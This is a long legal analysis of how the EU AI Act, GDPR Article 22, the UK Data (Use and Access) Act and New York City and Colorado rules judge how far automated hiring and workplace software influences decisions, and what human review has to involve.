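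The Commission applies this to two tools that check applicants against official records. The first, which is exempt, looks up a professional accreditation in a register, reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and passes any problem to HR or legal staff to follow up. The second, the background check, is high-risk and produces a risk score that employers can use to exclude applicants before anyone reads their files.

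The Act separates minor aids from tools that shape the decision by the kind of output they produce, but a wrong answer from an exempt tool can do as much harm. If an applicant's surname is misspelled in the register, the software may fail to confirm her credential, and she could lose the job. Staff follow-up protects her, and the Commission includes it in its description of the exempt tool. If the software automatically rejected every unconfirmed applicant, it would do more than confirm a credential, and the vendor would have trouble claiming the exemption.

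The same boundary applies to software that writes job descriptions, even when it uses no personal data. If the recruiter decides that the warehouse supervisor needs a forklift licence and three years' experience, lists the tasks, and asks the software to write the text, the European Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task. If the recruiter types only "warehouse supervisor" and the software adds a requirement for a degree in logistics, the software has decided who can apply, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk. The classification stays the same even if the recruiter approves the added requirement.

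The condition for **improving completed human work** applies when a person has finished an activity and produced a result, and the software improves that result without changing its substance. The European Commission points out that the legislators wrote "improve" and not "review". Software may flag errors or contradictions in a finished decision, or link each conclusion to the evidence for it. Software doesn't meet the condition if it proposes a substantially different answer, or if its changes would affect someone's rights or economic position.

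**Detecting patterns in decisions** allows software a larger role, because its findings may lead a person to reopen a decision. The European Commission sets three limits. The human assessment must already be complete. The software may only compare it with earlier assessments, not derive criteria from them and propose a new result. Any change must follow a proper human review, in which the reviewer considers the original evidence along with the software's finding, so the software has to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

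Suppose a manager rates twelve warehouse workers with similar records at 4 out of 5 and a thirteenth at 2. Software can meet the condition if it flags the difference to HR and shows the records without evaluating the workers or the manager. It doesn't meet the condition if it reports that the thirteenth rating should have been 4, because that is its own assessment.

**A preparatory task** takes place before the assessment and has very little effect on it. The legislators' examples include indexing, searching and linking files. The European Commission asks what role the task plays and how close it is to the final human decision. Software may give the person general information, such as the applicable legal provisions or the organisation's internal guidelines. If it is meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission considers its role decisive, and the condition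 does not apply.

The reasoning is that a recommendation on a case is already an assessment of it. A manager who receives "do not interview" starts from that conclusion, and her work becomes checking it. The Commission's rule doesn't depend on how often managers agree with the recommendations, so a vendor can apply it before selling the tool.

Selected facts can steer a decision without any recommendation. A screen that shows only an applicant's employment gaps and short stays in earlier jobs contains only facts, but few recruiters would read it as neutral. The European Commission says that tools showing facts without evaluative weight, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside point 4(a). None of its employment examples covers software that summarises an interview, although any summary selects and alters what was said. A summary arranged by competence, with comments on each,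 looks like an evaluation, while a shortened transcript looks preparatory unless it leaves out the candidate's best answer.

The table shows how little may separate the two sides. The left column comes from the Commission's draft. The right column combines examples from the draft with others that follow from the limits it sets.

| Exempt, or outside point 4 | High-risk, or likely to be |
|---|---|
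| Tells a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end | Recommends whether to renew it |
| Compiles attendance records that staff entered themselves | Flags or scores staff for poor attendance |
| Warns an employee that a parcel may have the wrong label | Reports her labelling errors to her manager to assess her |
| Advises an applicant on how to adapt her CV | Advises the employer on whether the CV suits the job |
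| Suggests busy areas that couriers may ignore | Offers less work to couriers who ignore the suggestions |

The European Commission's reasoning in the attendance example is awkward, because it places the software within point 4(b) for operating in employment monitoring, then exempts it partly because it does not monitor attendance. The result is sensible, since the software only rearranges entries that workers made. But the explanation would be little help to a vendor whose dashboard differs slightly, for example by sorting staff by number of absences.

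### Combined systems and agents

The four conditions would be easy to evade if a vendor could apply them to one component at a time. A screening product might have one part that extracts facts from each CV, a second that turns the job description into nine requirements, and a third that displays how many each applicant meets. Each part looks clerical on its own, but together they score applicants, showing the recruiter, for example, that one meets eight requirements and another meets four.

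The European Commission therefore treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. In such a combination, a component loses its exemption even if it performs only a narrow procedural task. A component keeps the exemption if it is separable and doesn't structure or feed the outputs that influence the decision. Software that sends an acknowledgement to every applicant would keep it. A CV organiser is exempt when recruiters search its database themselves, but it would probably lose the exemption if it supplied data for a ranking tool.

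The Commission extends this to agentic AI, meaning software that carries out linked actions towards a goal. The warehouse company might use an agent that checks each applicant's licence against the official register and then books interviews. Both tasks are exempt. But if the agent offers interviews only to people whose licence it could confirm, the two steps together determine who gets an interview. The agent has scored nobody and may not have profiled anybody, so the profiling rule might not cover it, but the rule on combined systems probably would.

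Responsibility is less clear when the employer combines the products. Two vendors may each sell an exempt product in good faith, and the warehouse company may connect them in a way neither vendor planned. The draft concerns components configured for a listed use but does not settle who has to classify the combined system. The company could become a provider under Article 25 if it has changed a product's intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

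### Who checks the classification

Vendors classify their own products, and nobody outside the company has to approve an exemption before the product goes on sale. Under Article 6(4), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the vendor must document its assessment before then and give it to the national authorities if they ask. The European Commission expects the document to describe the product's intended purpose and explain why the product would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the product does not profile people.

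The vendor must also register the exempt product in the EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty in the 2026 amendments, but Parliament and the member states kept it and deleted two of the entries that a vendor had to submit. The recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The duty to document an exemption starts in December 2027, together with the other rules for Annex III systems.

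The European Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy software. The database shows whether a vendor has claimed the exemption, but Article 6(4) entitles only national authorities to demand the vendor's full assessment. An employer can make seeing the assessment a condition of purchase. A rejected applicant has no such leverage and may not know which software the employer used.

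A vendor can also avoid the paperwork by deciding that its product falls outside point 4. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which presents the draft's examples online, lists products outside the high-risk uses separately from products inside them but exempt. Of these two groups, only the exempt products have to be documented and registered. A company selling quiz software for voluntary training has no entry in the database, so an authority checking whether employers use such products for appraisals has no list to work from.

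Market surveillance authorities can investigate a classification, order the vendor to comply with the high-risk requirements and demand corrective action. They can also fine a vendor if they find that it misclassified a product to get around the rules. How much this deters vendors will depend on how many products the authorities examine, and they will have no enforcement record until well after December 2027.

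### How much influence is material

The European Commission's draft sets no threshold for material influence, and its wording varies. The rules cover software if it "appreciably influences" a hiring decision or "meaningfully conditions" access to jobs, if a manager "significantly relies" on it, or if its scores are a "primary input". The Commission doesn't explain whether an appreciable influence is smaller than a material one.

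This matters for the pay tool but hardly for a tool that scores people, because the profiling rule applies to that tool regardless. A salary suggestion is a specific recommendation, so it cannot be preparatory, and the vendor can only argue that the tool does not make decisions because managers don't rely on it significantly. Managers at one customer might accept 95% of its suggestions, while managers at a second treat each suggestion as one quote among several and managers at a third rarely open the tool. But the vendor has to classify the product once, before any of these customers has bought it.

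The European Commission says a vendor must assess a product's intended use before the product reaches the market, but some of the Commission's examples rely on facts about how customers use a product, which nobody could have at that point. It mentions that appeals against a ride-hailing platform's pay algorithm rarely change the outcome, and that a public administration relies on software to finalise the posting of teachers and doctors. In practice, vendors will have to predict how much their customers will rely on the product, and a vendor with an incentive to predict low reliance is not the best judge of that.

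Another disagreement is whether the four conditions replace a test of risk or only add to one. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk where it poses no significant risk of harm, and this applies "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". The European Commission concludes that a system meeting a condition needs no separate risk assessment, even though some risk may remain. This reading makes the vendor's task shorter and more predictable. It also stops vendors from claiming that a product is harmless on general grounds outside the four conditions.

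The Commission ruled out a separate risk assessment, but it comes close to requiring one when it discusses software that predicts which candidates will succeed or helps to write job descriptions. It says that applying the conditions to such software requires considering the possible effect on candidates' careers and the risk of discrimination.

The difference would matter for a CV organiser that often fails to recognise foreign diplomas. When a recruiter searches the database for a logistics qualification, applicants with a Turkish or Ukrainian diploma may not appear. On a strict reading of the conditions, the software stays exempt because it doesn't rank or recommend anyone, and organising CVs is one of the Commission's examples of an exempt task. If a court also required vendors to show that their tools pose no significant risk, a vendor that knew about the failure could not claim the exemption.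 The second reading protects applicants better and fits the article's opening words, but every vendor of a minor tool would have to carry out a risk assessment to claim the exemption.

The Commission can change the conditions by delegated act. According to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, it may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

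The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published only the draft, on 19 May. It had consulted stakeholders and member states before writing the draft, and planned to consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises it on the Act, again before adopting a final text. The law firm Paul Weiss still described the guidelines as a draft in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), written after the amending law appeared on 24 July. Vendors preparing for December 2027 are therefore classifying their products by examples that the Commission may still rewrite.

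## How data protection law decides whether a person made the decision

Vendors classify their products under the AI Act before any employer has used them. Data protection law applies later, once an employer has used a tool on a particular person, and depends on whether a person or only the software made the decision. Its main provision, Article 22 of the GDPR, has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's duties for employment tools do not start until December 2027, so for now Article 22 is the main EU rule on rejections made by software.

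### The three conditions

Article 22(1) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) identified three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have such an effect on the person.

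The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly, relying partly on recital 71, which mentions "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". An automated rejection e-mail is an easy case. An applicant ranked 140th is a harder case, because nobody opened her file or rejected her.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026), that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge human involvement too. If the warehouse company regards the job offer as the decision, a manager made it after meeting three people. But for the 200 applicants below thirtieth place, the decision was the cut, and nobody took part in that.

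Losing a job opportunity is a significant effect, according to the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251. Shift allocation is less clear, since losing one Saturday shift matters less than losing half your hours. The ICO points out that similar decisions can affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. It advises organisations that can't tell the two groups apart to protect everyone.

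Regulators differ on whether a decision is automated when software applies a rule that a person wrote. WP251 treats a speeding fine based only on camera evidence as an automated decision, even if it involves no profiling. The ICO considers that a shop whose system rejects certain payment cards has made that decision itself, in advance. The company's knock-out rule for applicants without a forklift licence could therefore fall under Article 22 in the EU but outside the equivalent rules in the UK.

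### When the law allows an automated decision

The CJEU held in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if the applicant never objects or never learns that software rejected her. Article 22(2) makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or when she has given explicit consent.

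Employers are most likely to try the contract exception. WP251 gives the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates unless software first sifts out the irrelevant applications. The authorities accept that automation may be necessary there. The warehouse company has 230 applications, and at five minutes each, one recruiter could read them in about nineteen hours. The company would have trouble showing that it had no alternative.

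Explicit consent is a weak basis in recruitment because it must be freely given, and an applicant who expects to be rejected if she refuses isn't free to refuse. If the decision uses sensitive information such as health or union membership, the employer needs explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest, even if one of the three exceptions already applies.

An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 also lists an explanation of the decision, which the article does not mention.

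The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human intervention, a safeguard that comes after the decision, from human involvement, which comes before it and can take a case outside the rules. If the warehouse company lets rejected applicants appeal to a recruiter, it has provided a safeguard, but it has still made solely automated decisions about all of them, whether or not they appeal.

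### What a reviewer has to do

Almost every employer involves a person in the process, so most disputes concern the word "solely" in Article 22. In WP251, the authorities rejected a literal reading, under which one click on an approval button would take a decision outside the article. They require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, repeats this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

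A junior recruiter who needs permission to depart from the ranking lacks the authority. A manager who doesn't know that the software often fails to recognise foreign diplomas may lack the competence. If she reads the interview summaries but not the answers, she hasn't considered all the relevant data.

Under WP251, someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result doesn't count as a human decision-maker. But if software produces a recommendation and a person reviews it and considers other factors, the decision is not solely automated. Employers should record what people do, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, which is their analysis of the risks of using personal data.

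### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that people had made these decisions, because a specialist team in Kraków investigated the software's signals and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam district court had accepted this argument in 2021.

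The appeal court concluded that the human part of the process was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had and had not given the drivers a hearing. Article 22 therefore applied, and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

In the Ola case, drivers challenged practices including automatic deductions from their pay, and Ola could not show that a person had meaningfully reviewed the deductions. The court also required Ola to explain the fraud scores it gave drivers.

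The Uber ruling is more useful for employers because Uber had two reviewers and still lost. The company couldn't prove that they had the means to reach a different conclusion. An HR officer who dismisses a warehouse worker over low scores could face the same questions about her training and whether she heard the worker's side.

The ICO appears easier to satisfy, at least for minor sanctions. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning, which the ICO considers meaningful involvement. It doesn't mention asking the employee why she was late, although the manager can hardly assess the warning without knowing whether the company had changed her shift. A warning is far less serious than an account closure, which may explain the difference.

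### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the Uber case, the reviewers worked for the company whose software had issued the alert, but in SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another acted on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

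The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU found that SCHUFA's credit score met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as a probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically or that this was profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", so the CJEU concluded that the score significantly affected the consumer. Calculating the score was therefore itself a decision under Article 22.

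The CJEU then considered what would happen if, as SCHUFA argued, the score were only preparation. The bank would be the only decision-maker, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores, so it couldn't explain the logic to the customer. SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to. This would leave a gap in the customer's legal protection, and the two companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work.

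The ruling did not make all credit scoring illegal. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law on scoring provides a valid exception, and noted that the court seriously doubted that it does. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts when it decided whether the score was a decision. Another court would have to establish for itself how far a bank, or an employer, follows a score.

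### A vendor's candidate score

In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows reads SCHUFA as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. This may include a recruitment vendor, depending on whether the GDPR classes the vendor as a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf.

A company that sells background-risk scores from its own database to many employers is much like SCHUFA. If employers draw strongly on those scores, the seller probably makes automated decisions itself and needs one of the exceptions. A vendor that hosts screening software for the warehouse company and scores applicants against the warehouse company's criteria is more likely to be a processor. The warehouse company is then the controller for both the score and the rejection, so the applicant can hold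 it responsible for both.

The next question is how strongly the company draws on the score. The recruiter opens thirty files, and none of the other 200 applicants gets an interview. For them a low score always leads to rejection, which is at least as strong a link as in SCHUFA. The top thirty differ because a person reads their applications, and only three of them become finalists.

For the CJEU, it was enough that a bad score nearly always led to a refusal, even if a good one did not guarantee a loan. A single ranking for one vacancy can therefore be a solely automated decision about the 200 applicants rejected because they ranked low, and an aid to a human decision about the thirty a recruiter considers.

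The company could have the recruiter read all 230 applications with the scores beside them. If she invites eight people ranked below thirtieth, she has clearly used her own judgement. If she reads everything and still chooses the software's top thirty, the two tests may give different answers. She has done what a reviewer should do under WP251, but a court applying SCHUFA could see that low scores always led to rejection and conclude that she drew strongly on them.

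The CJEU didn't have to resolve this, because the Wiesbaden court had described a process in which bank staff could make little difference. Constant agreement should probably count as evidence of strong reliance, which the employer can answer by showing what the recruiter read and why she agreed. She may agree with a ranking because it is right, but without notes of her reasons, nobody can tell her apart from a colleague who clicked "approve" 230 times without assessing the rankings.

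### Explaining the score

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low.

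Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but it withheld other details as trade secrets. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. The customer went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive.

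The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU focused on whether she could understand the explanation. The judgment, as quoted by the German privacy site datenschutz notizen, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

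A useful explanation for the applicant ranked 140th might be that the software gave her no points for a logistics diploma from Turkey, and that with a recognised diploma she would have ranked 22nd. She could then challenge how the software treated her diploma. A statement that the software considers "education, skills and experience" would give her nothing to act on.

Vendors can still protect trade secrets, but they can't simply refuse to answer. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that considers the information a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The employer may not know how the vendor's software works, so it needs a contract that obliges the vendor to help it explain individual results.

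### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

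British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", while EU law leaves the definition to regulators and courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, but the law firm Kennedys notes in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* that the government may define it further in secondary legislation.

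The ICO proposes criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft it published for consultation on 31 March. Reviewers should assess the decision at a point where they can affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They also need enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and must take the relevant data into account. These criteria are close to WP251, but the ICO is more specific about several arrangements that employers might hope would count:

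- Spot checks don't make the unchecked decisions human ones. A recruiter who reads every tenth rejected CV has taken part in a tenth of the rejections.
- Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before the system assesses anyone.
- Entering the data doesn't count if the software then decides.
- Review after the employer has applied the decision comes too late, even if the reviewer could reverse it.

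Under the reform, a British employer can reject applicants automatically without showing that automation was necessary for a contract. The employer must tell them about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data. A screening tool that reads whole CVs could easily trigger these conditions, for example if it marks down an applicant for an employment gap that the CV explains by an illness.

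In the EU, the lawfulness of a rejection can therefore depend on human involvement. In the UK, human involvement mostly determines whether the applicant gets the safeguards, so an employer that wrongly believes a person made the decision is likely to fail to provide them.

The ICO found signs of this mistake when it examined evidence from more than 30 employers for a recruitment report, published on the same day as the draft. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), most employers said they used automated tools only to support decisions, but many of the tools made decisions without meaningful human involvement. The sample is too small to show how common this is in Britain, but the finding is a reason to doubt surveys, such as the one by Resume Genius, in which managers describe their own supervision of AI.

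The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when the law firm Edwin Coe wrote in *AI and recruitment* that it expected a final version later that year. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow.

### The EU proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, in the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus. Companies could have relied on the contract exception even where a person was able to make the decision. The warehouse company would no longer have had to explain why nobody could spend nineteen hours on 230 applications. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal as a move away from the general ban.

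Member states seem to have had little interest in the change. In February 2026 the presidency of the Council, where their governments negotiate, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, said the text appears to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, and welcomed this.

The AI half of the package moved faster. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a June commentary, said the two halves had "diverged sharply" after negotiators reached a provisional deal on AI on 7 May. That deal became the law that delayed the AI Act's employment duties. The change to Article 22 could return in the negotiations because the Council's draft does not bind Parliament, but employers can't plan on it.

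### Why a reviewer changes one classification and not the other

A company can take a ranking tool outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a recruiter properly review every application. The same tool remains high-risk under the AI Act however much people are involved, because it profiles applicants. Software too simple or too minor for the AI Act's high-risk list can still fall under Article 22 if it rejects someone without review.

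| What the company does | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks 230 applicants, and a recruiter opens thirty files | Probably applies to the other 200 | High-risk |
| Software ranks them, and a trained recruiter reads every file and can depart from the ranking | Probably doesn't apply | High-risk |
| A fixed rule rejects everyone without a licence, and nobody checks | May apply | Probably not an AI system |
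| Software confirms accreditations, and staff follow up any problem | Probably doesn't apply | Exempt |

The laws differ because the AI Act's duties apply to a product and its intended purpose, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns one person's case. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible, and a recruiter who could have opened file 140 was able to override the ranking. But she didn't open it, so she took no part in the decision about that applicant.

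When a person genuinely reviews an application, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22, including the right to contest the decision and the guaranteed explanation of the logic. In return, a person has read her application, which may be worth more. If the review is only nominal, she should still have the Article 22 rights, but she can't use them until she discovers that it was nominal. Employers know how the review works and have a reason to overstate it.

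When Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision, other parts of the GDPR still do. The applicant can ask for her data and correct mistakes in it, and under WP251 this includes the score, though the employer may not have to explain the logic behind it. The European Commission and the data protection authorities are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. According to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, they were due in 2026.

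### The 2027 enforcement action

Starting in 2027, national authorities will examine how employers apply Article 22. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, which authorities can join voluntarily. The EDPB says the action will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and on the related right of access, when employers use automated tools to screen candidates.

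Under this topic, an authority can ask an employer to say who reviewed the applications below the cutoff, and can check whether rejected candidates who asked about the software received an explanation they could understand.

How much pressure this puts on employers will vary by country. Twenty-five authorities took part in the 2026 action on transparency, and Mondaq's *Transparency Back In The Spotlight* (2026) notes that they could choose between enforcement and fact-finding. An employer in one member state might face a formal investigation while a competitor elsewhere fills in a questionnaire. Questionnaires could still be useful if authorities ask for records of the review as well as a description of it, since the British employers also described their tools as decision support.

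## How United States rules measure the weight of an automated output

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person has taken a real part in a decision. American rules mostly depend on how much the software contributes, and they describe that threshold in different words. New York City regulates tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Colorado's legislature wrote "substantial factor" in 2024 and "materially influence" in 2026. In California, the privacy agency regulates technology that can "substantially replace human decisionmaking", while the civil rights rules also cover technology that only facilitates a human decision. Employers in all three places could use the same screening tool, and some would have duties while others had none.

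### New York City's three alternatives

New York City's Local Law 144 was passed in 2021 and took effect in 2023. It applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation about candidates for hiring or promotion, if the output substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Employers that use such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not cover pay or dismissal.

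The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined the key phrase in rules it issued in 2023. An output substantially assists or replaces discretion in any of these situations:

1. The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
2. The output is one of several criteria, and the employer gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

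Suppose the warehouse company gives each finalist up to 100 points: 40 from the software, 30 from the interview and 30 from references. The software has the most weight, so the company needs an audit. If the company then merges the interview and references into one criterion, "manager's assessment", worth 60 points, the software no longer has the most weight, even though every candidate's total stays the same. The city could argue that the new criterion is really two, but its rules do not define "criterion".

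An employer can also dispute sole reliance by rewriting its policy. The company relied only on the ranking for the 200 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened. If it adds a check for incomplete forms and adopts a written policy of considering both, it can argue that the ranking was not the only factor. The city would then have to show that the form check made no real difference.

DCWP has to show that a tool meets one of the three descriptions, but the evidence is in the employer's scoring formula, written policy and interview notes, which the employer doesn't have to publish. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply doesn't have to record its reasons or tell anyone. By contrast, a vendor that claims an exemption under the EU's AI Act must document its reasons and register the product.

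### Compliance in New York

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reported that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required disclosures. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. An employer without a posted audit may use no such software, may give it too little weight for the law to apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

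New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one. The auditors called these only potential breaches, so some may have an explanation, but a few borderline cases would not account for the gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called current enforcement "ineffective".

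DCWP had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Without disclosure, applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list inconsistent handling of complaints and inadequate review of the bias audits. They report that DCWP has committed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better complaint handling would help applicants who already suspect a tool. To check how much weight an employer gives a score, DCWP would have to ask for the formula and some completed assessments.

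Posted audits also have limits. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also omit some historical data from an audit if they disclose the omission.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", as the law firm Krieg DeVault quotes it. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision, and was capable of altering the outcome.

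That last element set a low threshold. If the warehouse company's software contributed 10 points out of 100, it could still decide a close contest between two finalists, so the act would have covered it. New York City's second alternative would not cover it, because other criteria weigh more. The Colorado act would also have been harder to escape by rewriting a formula, because merging two criteria doesn't change whether 10 points can alter a result.

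Employers never had to apply this test. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the act's start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and that the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, after the AI company xAI challenged the act. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. According to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the original will never take effect, so there is no enforcement record showing how well its broad wording would have worked.

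According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement also dropped several duties, including the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessment. Employers will instead have to give notice that they use a tool, explain adverse outcomes, help people correct their data and offer human review. These duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

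### Material influence in the 2026 act

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an output materially influences a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and also affects the outcome. The act lists ranking, scoring, recommending and constraining as ways of affecting an outcome, and excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

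In 2024 the output only had to be capable of altering the result, but now it must affect the result. If a manager would have hired the same person without the score, an employer can argue that the score had no effect. The list of examples weakens this argument because it includes a ranking that enters the decision.

The act also excludes some tools, including those that only summarise or organise information for a person and produce no score or other inference that materially influences the decision. It excludes advertising too, although the software that chose who saw the supervisor's vacancy would be on the EU's high-risk list. In employment, the act covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it probably doesn't cover a delivery platform's ratings of self-employed couriers. The European Commission's draft includes freelancers.

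### The presumption in Colorado's draft rules

The act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through rules, including presumptions. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two possible standards for public comment. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the lower standard treats a factor as de minimis only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under that standard, a factor could count even if others mattered more.

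The department revised the proposal on 6 October. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) sets out the presumption in the revised draft. (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology.) The department presumes material influence when:

- the output narrows the options, sets a threshold, or ranks, scores, classifies or otherwise judges an individual;
- the decision-maker reviews the output, or someone uses it to screen what reaches her; and
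- the output is consistent with the decision.

The employer can then show that the output was only a de minimis factor, using evidence that the decision-maker never consulted it, that she independently analysed substantial primary evidence, or that she had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. The employer can also cite outcomes that went against the software's output. The department would also consider whether the employer instructs staff in internal materials to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool processes data that no manager could reasonably review.

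According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft's employment examples show that the department presumes a software score influenced a manager even if she interviews every candidate for promotion and reads their files. Replacing the numbers with labels from "strongest" to "weakest" doesn't remove that presumption. An employer that buys a shortlist from a staffing firm is still responsible for compliance if it makes the decision.

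Giving a software score the same weight as other scores doesn't exempt an employer from the Colorado act either. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) describes a model notice from the August draft, which tells an unsuccessful candidate that a software score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. In New York City, the same score would fall outside the second alternative because it doesn't count more than the interviewers' scores.

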